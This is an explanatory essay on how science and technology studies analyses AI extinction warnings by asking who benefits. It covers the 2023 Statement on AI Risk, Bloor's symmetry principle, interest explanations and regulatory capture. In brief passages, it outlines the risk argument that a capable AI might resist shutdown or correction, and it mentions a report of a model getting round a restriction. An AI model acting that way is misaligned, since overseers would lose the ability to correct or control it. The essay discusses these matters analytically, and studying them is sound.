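# How science and technology studies analyses AI extinction warnings by asking who benefits

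## The dispute over AI extinction warnings and the question of who benefits

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how scientific knowledge and technology take shape in society. Researchers in the field ask who pays for research, whose expertise counts and how a claim comes to seem credible. In recent years, critics of the AI industry have asked similar questions about the claim that advanced AI carries a real chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control (the "extinction claim"). Many of these critics ask who gains when people make and believe the claim, an approach known as interest-based analysis. The dispute over this approach is partly about AI and partly about method, because it is unclear how much anyone can learn about extinction by finding out who benefits from talk of it.

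### The extinction claim

The usual argument for extinction risk starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what an AI system should aim at, which means a very capable system may pursue a goal its makers never intended. Almost any goal gives such a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. If it also becomes far more capable than humans, people may be unable to correct or stop it.

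Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They add that a system that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, leaving people little time to react. They also describe a separate route to extinction that doesn't require AI to have goals of its own, in which malicious people use it to design pathogens or chemical weapons.

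*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a two-premise argument that AI will destroy humanity. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The extinction claim is weaker than the argument's conclusion, because it is only that there is a real chance of this happening. Someone who gives the first premise a 50% chance, and the second a 20% chance if the first holds, would put the chance of extinction at 10%. To bring that figure close to zero, a critic has to show that at least one premise is very improbable, not just that both are uncertain.

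An argument of that kind is an object-level rebuttal. It tries to show that a claim is false or unsupported by addressing the premises or evidence rather than the speakers. A critic might challenge the first premise by arguing that AI progress will stall, or the second by arguing that people could reliably shut down a dangerous system.

### The 2023 statement and the editorial in *Nature*

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the organisers said they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

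The statement made news because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The signatories also included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Others had no obvious stake in an AI company, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

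The sentence contained no argument, no probability and no date. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response published the next day, addressed these omissions. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Demanding that the leaders' conduct match their words already shifts attention from the warning to the people giving it.

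In June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* went further, publishing an editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors had two main complaints. The first was that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. The second was that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and rules, leaving less room for other perspectives. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the journal lacked the expertise to dismiss the risk.

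In a 2023 essay for Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo described two ways the firms might gain. First, a distant threat costs little to address. Calo expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less than dealing with biased systems, lost jobs and energy use. Second, the warnings advertise the technology, because businesses and governments will fear being left behind without something powerful enough to end human existence.

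Calo also knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely worried. The essay's claims about markets are independent of its argument that the risk is low. Calo saw no obvious path from the models of 2023, which predicted the next word, sound or pixel, to a system that could form a hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Press coverage often presents the dispute as one between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. People associate AI safety with loss of control and catastrophe, and AI ethics with present harms such as bias and surveillance. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives this view some support. It compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found that words such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" distinguished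 the ethics papers, while the safety papers had more to do with catastrophic risks, technical bugs and attacks on models.

The comparison also makes safety and ethics research look less like opposing camps. Most of the safety literature is fairly mundane, and its most frequent topics include poor modelling choices, systems that fit one dataset too closely and faulty benchmarks. Both communities worry about systems nobody can interpret, unreliable tests of ability and weak governance. The language of the two sets of papers has grown more similar over the years, with safety papers moving more towards ethics papers than the reverse, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence. They classified papers as ethics by conference and as safety largely by laboratory or individual researcher, so their study compares bodies of work and cannot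 show how many people belong to each side.

Many people fit neither label. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, signed the 2023 statement. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on both AI ethics and safety and is one of the two researchers who made the comparison. Such cases are a problem for any analysis that assigns each community a single interest and infers its members' views from it.

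### Three questions with different answers

This dispute mixes at least three questions: whether the extinction claim is true, why people make it, and how making it affects, for instance, investment, law or the standing of the people who make it.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at the company, put the chance of extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the figure assumed a lack of proper safeguards.

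Richard Seymour, one of the sharpest critics of Coxon and Hubinger, does not doubt that they speak in good faith in his Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Coxon's resignation is some further evidence of sincerity, since leaving a job usually involves a sacrifice.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking towards stock-market listings, and investors who are asked for enormous sums want to hear that the product is very powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks can also be real. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on incentives. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the ones described in the essay promote help with book clubs, children's fan letters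 and eulogies. These commercials are evidence of how firms advertise AI to consumers, but they do not show that fear of extinction brings in customers or capital.

Neither finding shows whether the extinction claim is true. To dispute the claim itself, Seymour argues that a large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots, has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. In this account, researchers talk about a model's goals because doing so helps them predict its output. The argument for extinction depends on treating these convenient descriptions as real causes that can produce new goals, such as self-preservation.

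This rebuttal addresses the extinction claim itself, so it would be just as strong if every warning lost Anthropic money. A defender of the claim could reply with an argument that is also about AI rather than who benefits: the danger depends on whether a system acts to prevent people from correcting it, and a system could do that whether or not philosophers agree to call the cause of its behaviour a goal.

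Whether a warning is true, whether the person giving it is sincere, and who benefits from it are therefore separate questions. For example, a cynical executive can repeat a true warning to raise a company's share price, which a sincere person's mistaken warning can also happen to do.

### From "firms gain" to "no answer needed"

The contested inference starts from the effects of a warning and ends with a verdict on whether it deserves a reply. Laid out in full, it goes something like this:

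1. AI firms gain from the extinction warning.
2. People who gain from a claim are likely to make it whether or not it is true.
3. So the fact that AI firms and their employees give the warning is weak evidence for the extinction claim.
4. Nothing else supports the extinction claim. (This is the further premise. Steps 1 to 3 do not supply it.)
5. So nobody needs to answer the warning.

Critics seldom state the whole sequence, and some clearly reject its last step. Calo and Seymour, for example, both go on to argue about the risk itself. The *Nature* editorial comes closer to that step, since its headline is a call to stop talking about the subject. But readers can also take it as a view about priorities that leaves open whether the claim is true.

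Step 3 is a familiar kind of caution. Ball (2026), for example, holds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Ball adds that most of their predictions have been wrong, but a poor track record would count against a forecaster who had nothing to gain, too. Step 3 applies much better to the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement than to Robock or Kane.

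Step 4 of the inference needs the most support, and how much it needs depends on the warning. The 2023 statement offered readers nothing except the standing of its signatories. It was testimony, meant to show how many experts were worried, so readers deciding how much weight to give it may reasonably ask what the signatories stand to gain. The two-premise argument states its premises openly, and someone who has never heard of OpenAI can check them for flaws. Step 4 is true of that argument only if the premises have no support of their own. Showing this requires rebutting the premises directly, which the inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

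Few readers can judge for themselves how powerful AI systems will become, so most people who accept the first premise do so partly on the word of experts, many of whom work for AI firms. Interest-based analysis therefore has some bearing even on the explicit argument. It gives a reason to look for independent support for the premise, but it does not show that no such support exists.

### The traditions critics draw on

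Critics who ask who benefits draw on several bodies of scholarship:

- the sociology of scientific knowledge, on why groups hold the beliefs they hold
- the sociology of expectations, on public statements about a technology's future
- hype studies, on inflated promises and the people who spread them
- performativity theory, on statements that change what they describe
- securitization theory, on how an issue becomes an existential threat in politics
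- research on boundary-work, on who gets to count as an expert
- agnotology, on how people produce ignorance and doubt

Much recent work mixes them, often with the related idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and institutionally backed vision of the future that technology will bring. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses that idea to examine how competing accounts of AI risk, including extinction, constrain what governments do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies it to essays by Altman and Amodei and finds the same mechanism in both, despite the differences between the two men and their companies. It concludes that the vision comes with the position such firms occupy and is not merely a communication strategy they chose. Two essays are limited evidence for such a general finding, but if it holds, an analyst can explain the executives' rhetoric without accusing anyone of lying.

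Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, combines hype studies with work on expectations and performativity to ask who benefits from circulating fears of extinction, and answers that the fears justify concentrating control over AI in a few hands. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves describes its feasibility as strongly controversial in the introduction, but in the discussion treats AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". That claim is about what engineers can build, and an analysis of investors and their speeches cannot establish it.

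## The symmetry principle: explaining true and false beliefs alike

In the 1970s some sociologists of scientific knowledge adopted the symmetry principle, the rule that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. A critic who attributes belief in the AI extinction claim to money and disbelief to clear thinking breaks this rule. The arguments for and against the rule therefore matter to anyone who asks who benefits from AI warnings.

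### The Strong Programme

The symmetry principle came out of the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, where the philosopher David Bloor and the sociologist Barry Barnes taught science students about science and society. The unit's early members had scientific backgrounds, and as Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, they shared the habit of looking for causes. Bloor called the approach the Strong Programme and set out its four tenets in a 1976 book, *Knowledge and Social Imagery*:

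- Causality: the sociologist looks for what causes people to hold a belief.
- Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones.
- Symmetry: the same types of cause should explain both.
- Reflexivity: the same kind of explanation must apply to sociology itself.

A sociologist could be impartial without being symmetrical, for instance by explaining true beliefs through good evidence and false ones through upbringing. Symmetry rules this out, but evidence still matters. Bloor (1998), in *Sociology of knowledge*, treats reasoning and sense experience as necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge. Two groups with equally good eyesight and logic can still disagree about what they have seen, and the sociologist looks for differences in their conventions and institutions to explain why.

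The philosopher Larry Laudan defended nearly the opposite rule in 1977. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, quotes Laudan's "arationality assumption", under which sociologists may explain a belief only when its rational merits cannot explain it. On this view, a historian explains why astronomers accept that the Earth goes round the Sun by pointing to the evidence, and needs sociology only to explain why some people reject the idea.

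Bloor and Barnes rejected this division of labour, which its critics call the "sociology of error". *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) gives an example. Dozens of social scientists had studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water, and almost all assumed that fluoridation was scientifically correct. They asked why some people opposed it, and suggested that the opponents were confused, alienated or poorly educated. They almost never mentioned the scientific evidence that the opponents raised.

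Bloor and Barnes objected to such work partly because they were relativists. They held that standards of good reasoning come from social life, and that no standard is rational independently of a group accepting it. Many philosophers reject this view, but the symmetry principle also has a more practical defence. The sociologist Harry Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, points out that an analyst who explains only the mistaken side must first know which side is mistaken. The analyst's opinion on that may come from upbringing without the analyst noticing.

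Bloor told Briatte that the symmetry principle calls for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. It presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. Critics often take it to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, a reading Bloor called a fantasy of the critics.

### Explaining both sides of the AI dispute

Collins illustrates the principle with a religious disagreement. Many people in Northern Ireland believe the bread and wine at mass only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the South believe they become the body and blood. A sociologist can explain both views by upbringing, and either could still be correct. Collins doesn't believe the bread and wine change, and attributes this largely to being a scientifically minded, atheist Jew.

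An analyst can apply the same procedure to AI by first identifying types of cause that might explain why some people accept the extinction claim, such as commercial interest, professional training or trust in colleagues. The analyst then considers whether the same types of cause might explain why other people reject it. If OpenAI's business explains why Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement, Meta's business may explain why its leaders did not. If years of working on loss of control make safety researchers more likely to fear it, years of documenting bias may make ethics researchers more likely to see that fear as a distraction. These explanations are hypotheses, and an analyst needs further evidence to show that a particular interest caused a particular belief.

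An analyst who applies the symmetry principle might find that money matters a great deal on one side of the debate and hardly at all on the other. But an analyst who finds no money behind a sceptic's view still has to look for other social causes, such as academic standing, instead of concluding that the sceptic simply saw the truth.

Collins sets out the possible combinations of explanations in a table. Adapted to AI, it looks like this:

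| Why some people accept the extinction claim | Why others reject it | What follows about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Social causes | Social causes | Nothing: it may be true or false |
| Social causes | They can see that it is false | It is false |
| They can see that it is true | Social causes | It is true |

In the second and third rows, the verdict comes entirely from the words "can see", which the analyst put in at the start, and not from the social explanation of the other side. So a critic who tries to refute the warnings with a social explanation has either left open whether they are true or assumed that they are false.

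Collins argues that an analyst is forced into one of those two rows only if one side can perceive the truth directly, or nearly so. Nobody can do that with the extinction claim. Both sides rely on theories, forecasts and tests of existing systems, and they disagree about how to interpret them. Collins allows that an analyst might treat a near-complete scientific consensus as a stand-in for direct perception, although this would not teach anyone much. AI experts have reached no such consensus about extinction.

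Siding with Laudan instead would still not let a critic use a social explanation of the extinction claim in place of a rebuttal. Under his arationality assumption, the critic may give a social explanation only after showing that reasons and evidence do not account for people's belief in the claim. Showing this would take something close to a rebuttal of the claim itself. Under the symmetry principle, the critic can start explaining straight away but cannot draw a conclusion about whether the claim is true.

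Those who favour symmetry disagree about whether AI systems' behaviour can help explain people's beliefs about them. Collins thinks analysts should act as though the natural world has no effect on what people believe about it. Bloor, in *T. S. Kuhn and the Sociology of Science*, considers it a false stereotype that sociological explanations deny the role of the material world. Suppose two researchers read the same report of an AI model getting round a restriction, and only one becomes alarmed. Bloor could count the model's behaviour among the causes of that alarm and ask why the two researchers reacted differently. Collins would leave the model's behaviour out and study how people argued about the report.

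Shapin (1995), another early member of the Edinburgh unit, rejects the idea that social influence contaminates knowledge. His survey *Here and Everywhere* argues that people could not have scientific knowledge without it. The director of a large physics experiment does not know every part of it directly and has to trust specialists. Scientists therefore believe much of what they know, including things that nobody doubts, because their colleagues believe it. The engineer who thinks AI will wipe out humanity and the professor who thinks the idea is absurd may both hold their views for the same reason.

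Reflexivity means asking who benefits from the critics' work too. Brian Martin, a physicist who moved into science studies, wrote that the most obvious beneficiaries of that field are the academics in it, who gain publications, status, conference visits and sometimes jobs. A scholar who argues that AI doom is a sales pitch can gain in the same ways. The scholar gains far less money than an AI executive, which matters for how far to trust each of them. But a critic who thinks academic rewards don't invalidate the critic's own arguments should accept that a salary doesn't invalidate a safety researcher's.

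### Freedman's objection

Freedman, a philosopher, shares Bloor and Barnes's relativism but thinks they were wrong to infer the symmetry principle from it. People sometimes hold a belief because they have checked it against a standard of good reasoning. Freedman argues that this is a different type of cause from a grudge or a mind-altering drug.

In one of Freedman's examples, someone glances out of the window, sees a bird on the windowsill and believes it is there. The next day the person reflects that the sun was out, nothing blocked the view and the bird chirped. The person still believes there was a bird, but a full explanation of the belief now has to mention standards of reliability, which played no part the day before.

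Another example shows that people can follow their community's standards and still reach a false belief. Freedman knew a Jehovah's Witness whose community held her responsible for her own rape. Other survivors had told her it was not her fault. She weighed the two views by her community's standards and concluded that the only rational explanation was that she was to blame. The belief was false, but nobody could explain why she held it without mentioning her reasoning.

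The objection is persuasive in the AI case. One engineer might fear extinction because everyone at the office does, and another because they worked through the argument and found no flaw in it. An analyst who attributed both beliefs to company culture would be wrong about the second engineer. But sceptics can also either copy their colleagues or check an argument. Freedman distinguishes between ways of reaching a belief, so critics can't use the distinction to justify giving social explanations for only one side's beliefs.

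The Strong Programme's best answer is to accept that standards of evidence cause beliefs and to count those standards as social causes. People learn what counts as good evidence from teachers and colleagues, and a sociologist can study why one group's standards differ from another's. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* goes further and argues that sociologists should explain scientific rationality itself, including what separates science from non-science, by its institutional basis. In the AI dispute, a sociologist might ask why some researchers accept a chain of reasoning about future systems as evidence while others want experiments on existing ones.

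Freedman anticipates this answer. If a careful inference and a grudge are the same type of cause merely because both are social, then "same type" means almost nothing. That seems right, and it makes the symmetry principle weaker than it first sounds. Under the principle, analysts still may not choose a type of explanation according to whether they think the belief is true. This is the part that matters for AI, since a critic who treats a social explanation as a refutation has usually chosen it because they think the belief is false.

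### Can an analyst stay neutral?

An analyst who treats both sides of a dispute symmetrically may still end up helping one of them. Scott, Richards and Martin each tried to study an ongoing scientific dispute this way, and each found that the side with less scientific authority welcomed the work while the other side resented it.

Pam Scott studied a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into a new Australian laboratory. Farmers opposed the plan, and the laboratory's supporters dismissed their fears as irrational. Scott showed that values and politics had shaped the supporters' decisions too. The plan's opponents then invited Scott to address farmers' groups, while its supporters called the research partisan.

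Brian Martin interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents of fluoridation in Australia and sent them all a draft paper. Five opponents commented on it. Only two supporters replied, one to refuse any association with the article and the other to ask not to appear in it.

Evelleen Richards studied the claim that large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Linus Pauling, the Nobel laureate who promoted the treatment, gave Richards access to extensive files. Charles Moertel was an oncologist at the Mayo Clinic, where a trial had found no benefit. He read an early paper from the study and admired the half that gave a social explanation of the case for vitamin C, but condemned the half that treated orthodox cancer medicine in the same way.

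Scott and colleagues concluded that a symmetrical analysis almost always helps the side with less scientific credibility. They also thought that posing as neutral is one of the best ways to help one side, because people give more weight to an authority who seems independent than to an ally.

Three cases are a small sample, the researchers are reporting on themselves, and in all three the scientific establishment was mainly on one side. The weaker party in the AI dispute is harder to identify. Eminent people signed the 2023 statement, yet *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about the subject. A symmetrical study might help the sceptics in one setting and those giving the warnings in another.

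In the reply *Captives and victims*, Collins (1991) agreed that the underdog usually benefits but denied that this made neutrality pointless. Collins distinguished how researchers work from the effect of their results. A sociologist who finds that poverty is worse than a government admits will embarrass the government, but the research may still be unbiased. By the same reasoning, a critic's neutral analysis of AI warnings would remain neutral even if a lobbyist later used it.

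Scott, Richards and Martin answered that researchers who know in advance which side a method will help are not neutral when they choose it. The method also affects who will talk to them and show them documents. In their view, a critic of AI warnings should be open about taking part in the dispute, and may use social analysis to campaign against the AI companies.

Many in the field have since moved towards openly taking sides. In *Behind the Screens*, Lynch describes how scholars went from worrying about being captured by underdogs to looking for underdogs to help.

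### Critique and "post-truth"

By 2004 Bruno Latour, one of the best-known figures in STS, was worried that people outside the field had learned to use critique. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam* (Latour, 2004) quotes a Republican strategist who advised politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent years drawing attention to the uncertainty involved in making scientific facts, and he wondered whether that had been a mistake.

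Latour also saw a resemblance between popular versions of social critique and conspiracy theories. In both, people disbelieve what others say and then explain it by powerful hidden forces. Latour thought critics got away with this by applying different standards to different things. They treat things they don't believe in, such as religion, as projections of people's wishes. They use things they do believe in, such as economic forces or social domination, to explain what other people do, and never treat these as projections too.

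A critic who calls superintelligence a Silicon Valley fantasy and capitalism the real force behind it is open to this charge. The critic could answer it with evidence both that the fear of superintelligence is unfounded and that capitalism produced it. Latour wanted critics to get closer to the facts, which here would mean examining the systems and tests that people cite as well as the people who cite them.

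The argument resumed after the Brexit vote and the US election of 2016, when commentators began to talk of a "post-truth" era in which facts count for less than emotion. The social theorist Steve Fuller urged STS to claim the era as a consequence of applying symmetry to everything. Sismondo (2017) disagreed in *Post-truth*, arguing that when STS scholars say accepted knowledge could be otherwise, they rarely mean that it could *easily* be otherwise, because producing knowledge takes infrastructure, effort and ways of checking results. Sismondo added that people compete over which truths are important as well as over what is true. Critics of AI warnings may therefore argue about priorities alone, as the *Nature* editorial does on one reading.

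In *STS as science or politics*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) argued that Sismondo had judged the field too leniently. Whatever its scholars intended, they wrote, the logic of symmetry invites the distrust of experts that populists exploit. They proposed that STS scholars use their knowledge of how expertise works to help tell real scientific disagreements from counterfeit ones, like those that tobacco companies paid scientists to keep up, and to judge who has relevant experience. In the AI dispute, these scholars could study how far the relevant experts agree about extinction and whether anyone is misrepresenting the level of agreement. But they are experts on "the nature of consensus, not the substantive findings of science", as Collins and colleagues put it, so they would have no special authority on whether people could control a very advanced AI system.

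Others think this account is unfair to the field. Jasanoff (2020), in *No Funeral Bells*, objects that it does not reflect what STS scholars have learned about public reasoning, and that truth alone never governed politics. Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, goes back to what Bloor meant by symmetry. An analyst who follows the principle keeps personal convictions out of the explanation but may still hold them, and does not try to win or settle the dispute. A critic of AI warnings can therefore explain both camps symmetrically in one article and argue in another that the extinction claim is false, provided the second article has its own arguments.

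Lynch also warns against reversing the sociology of error by belittling established science and giving more credit to a promising alternative. Lynch argues that people misunderstand symmetry if they think it encourages this. Critics of AI warnings can easily make the same mistake if they explain the experts' fear by their interests but leave the sceptics' confidence unexplained. This is what the fluoridation researchers did, with the roles reversed. Because many of the critics' targets are famous scientists and rich executives, explaining away the warnings can look like healthy scrutiny of the powerful.

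## Interest explanations and the record of who gains from AI warnings

In the sociology of science, an interest explanation accounts for why a group holds or promotes a belief by what the group stands to gain or protect. One example is the claim that AI firms warn of extinction because they profit from doing so. An analyst who suspects this needs evidence connecting the profit to the warning.

To build an interest explanation, the analyst picks a group, works out what is in its interest, and lists the rival beliefs its members could have held instead. The analyst then traces how the interest caused the belief. This last step is the hardest, and arguments that AI doom is a sales pitch often skip it after identifying an incentive.

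### What an interest is

Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, starts from the everyday meaning of "interest". Something is in a person's interest if it would help them reach their goals in their situation. People know their goals but can be wrong about their interests. Interests needn't be selfish. For example, someone who wants to save humankind may have an interest in ending world hunger.

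An AI executive who wants to be rich has an interest in high revenue, and so does one who sincerely believes that a careful company must stay at the frontier to make AI safe, because staying there costs billions. Evidence that warnings bring in revenue would therefore not show which kind of executive was giving them.

Ylikoski also distinguishes actions that merely serve an interest from actions that people take to pursue it. Suppose a doctor who owns shares in a vaccine maker warns of a flu epidemic. The warning serves the doctor's financial interest, but the shares explain the warning only if they were part of the doctor's reason for giving it.

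Another requirement, for Ylikoski, is that an explanation always accounts for why one thing happened rather than some particular alternative. An old joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton illustrates this. When a prison priest asked why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of grocery stores.

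The question "Why do AI executives warn of extinction?" is similarly ambiguous. Ryan Calo's point that a distant threat costs little to address might explain why executives talk about extinction rather than bias. It does not explain why they talk about danger at all instead of only about curing diseases, or why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement while Meta's leaders did not.

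Interests also explain what people say more easily than what they believe. People can choose what to say in public, but they can't decide to believe something because it would benefit them. Interests can still influence beliefs indirectly, by affecting which evidence people see. For example, someone whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models will see more of it than someone whose job is to sell the models.

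### Pearson, Yule and the measurement of association

One of the best-known interest explanations concerns a technical quarrel between two British statisticians, Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie analysed it in a 1978 article and again in his 1981 book *Statistics in Britain*.

Pearson and Yule disagreed about how to measure the association between two things that people record as categories, such as whether patients were vaccinated and whether they survived. Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, used records of a smallpox epidemic in Sheffield:

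| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 3,951 | 200 |
| Unvaccinated | 278 | 274 |

About 5% of the vaccinated patients died, compared with about 50% of the unvaccinated. Statisticians wanted a single number for the strength of such an association, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning a perfect one.

One of Yule's measures, Q, uses the products of the table's two diagonals. Multiplying 3,951 by 274 gives 1,082,574, and multiplying 200 by 278 gives 55,600. Dividing the difference between these products by their sum gives a Q of 0.90. Another measure, phi, divides the same difference by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For Sheffield, phi is only 0.48.

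Pearson's method, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind each pair of categories. For "recovered" and "died", this might be a scale of severity, with death above some cut-off point. The method also assumes that both hidden quantities follow bell curves, and estimates how strongly they would correlate if someone could measure them. For Sheffield, the estimate is about 0.77.

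Yarnold (2016), in *Novometric Statistical Analysis and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, traces the disagreement to Pearson's assumption that the categories reflect something continuous and Yule's assumption that they are truly separate. Yule thought Pearson's assumption absurd for deaths, since everyone who has died of smallpox is equally dead.

MacKenzie attributed the disagreement to Pearson's commitment to eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by influencing who has children. Pearson wanted to show that people inherit mental qualities as strongly as physical ones. Researchers could measure the heights of brothers and calculate an ordinary correlation, but for qualities such as conscientiousness, Pearson had only teachers' judgements, which sorted pupils into categories. To compare the two kinds of quality, he needed a measure for categories that meant the same thing as an ordinary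 correlation, which the tetrachoric method was meant to provide. Yule had no eugenics programme and did not need such a measure, so he could use different measures for different purposes.

Ylikoski restates MacKenzie's claim as a counterfactual. If Pearson had not been committed to eugenics, he would not have chosen the same research topics, and so would not have developed the same statistical methods. On this account, Pearson's political goal led to a scientific goal, which led to a method, and he could have reasoned carefully and honestly throughout.

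Some evidence supports the counterfactual. Pearson lost interest in measures of association when his practical statistical work moved to other topics. The contrast with Yule also gives some support, although other differences between the two men could explain it.

In a related study of Pearson's quarrel with the early followers of Mendel, MacKenzie and Barry Barnes looked first for technical explanations. They turned to wider social interests only after concluding that the two sides had similar evidence and that differences in training were too small to explain the dispute. A critic of AI warnings who followed the same order would start with the arguments that AI could cause extinction before asking who benefits from the warnings.

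MacKenzie also wanted to explain the work of other statisticians in Pearson's department, although he could not tell how many of them cared about eugenics. Some may just have enjoyed the mathematics or wanted a career. But Pearson had considerable control over the department's research and could steer it towards his own goals. Ylikoski calls this "intentional filtering", meaning that the interests of the people in control help to explain what everyone else does. An AI company might filter research in the same way by choosing which safety projects to fund and which results to publish, even if all its researchers were sincere.

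### Do analysts find interests or invent them?

Steve Woolgar, another sociologist of science, criticised interest explanations in 1981, using MacKenzie's work as a main example. Analysts infer interests from what people wrote and did, then use those interests to explain the same writing and actions. Woolgar argued that analysts thereby construct the interests they claim to find. Scientists also accuse one another of having interests, and he thought sociologists should study how people make such accusations instead of adding their own.

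The objection applies well to careless criticism of AI firms. If an executive warns of extinction, a critic can say the firm wants to impress investors with its product. If the executive plays the danger down, the critic can say the firm wants to avoid regulation. An interest that explains either statement equally well doesn't explain why the executive made one rather than the other.

Barnes and MacKenzie replied the same year. Barnes defended asking why beliefs change as well as how. MacKenzie rejected the idea that a historical explanation has to meet a positivist standard of proof. Claims about interests are open to revision, as are most other claims about the past.

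Ylikoski takes their side and argues that Woolgar's real target was explanation in general, since every explanation takes something for granted. The analyst can still go on to ask where an interest came from. Ylikoski also rejects the complaint that interest explanations turn people into puppets, because they assume that people reason about how to reach their goals. For Ylikoski, MacKenzie's real challenge is to find evidence for the counterfactual. This answers Woolgar well where the evidence exists, but it doesn't support a critic who can point only to an incentive.

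Another worry is that an analyst may reverse cause and effect. In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's book, the geneticist Edwards praised the chapter on Pearson and Yule but thought the social theory unnecessary, because it was obvious wherever it succeeded. The theory also seemed to fail for R.A. Fisher, the next great British statistician. MacKenzie suggested that eugenics had drawn Fisher, a mathematician by training, to statistics and genetics. But Fisher had used his school mathematics prizes to buy natural history books, including Darwin's works, and Edwards thought it more likely that the science had led him to eugenics.

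Sam Altman's case raises a similar problem. In February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A stake in the company cannot have caused that view, but it could still help explain why he went on expressing it or why he later changed emphasis.

People also sometimes reach conclusions that go against their interests. Golinski (1990), in *The Theory of Practice and the Practice of Theory*, recounts a case from the historian Peter Galison. In 1973 a team of physicists in Batavia, Illinois, expected not to find an effect called neutral currents and wanted to oppose rivals who said they had. Its own results kept showing the effect. "At present I do not see how to make these effects go away," one of the team's leaders wrote. An analyst who looked only at the team's interests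 would have predicted the wrong conclusion.

### The regulatory capture hypothesis

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In the case of AI warnings, the hypothesis is that leading firms talk about extinction to get rules that protect them from competition.

In the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers made money from the ban. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so it has its own interest in how governments regulate AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

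If the hypothesis is right, one would expect several things:

- Firms warn more when regulation is near.
- They support rules that burden their rivals.
- They oppose rules that bind themselves.
- People with no stake in AI firms seldom give such warnings.

### When the firms gave warnings

The events of spring 2023 fit the prediction about timing. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction, while European lawmakers were negotiating the EU's AI Act. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, which made governments, researchers and the public pay more attention to AI. That attention could have increased both the warnings and the plans for regulation.

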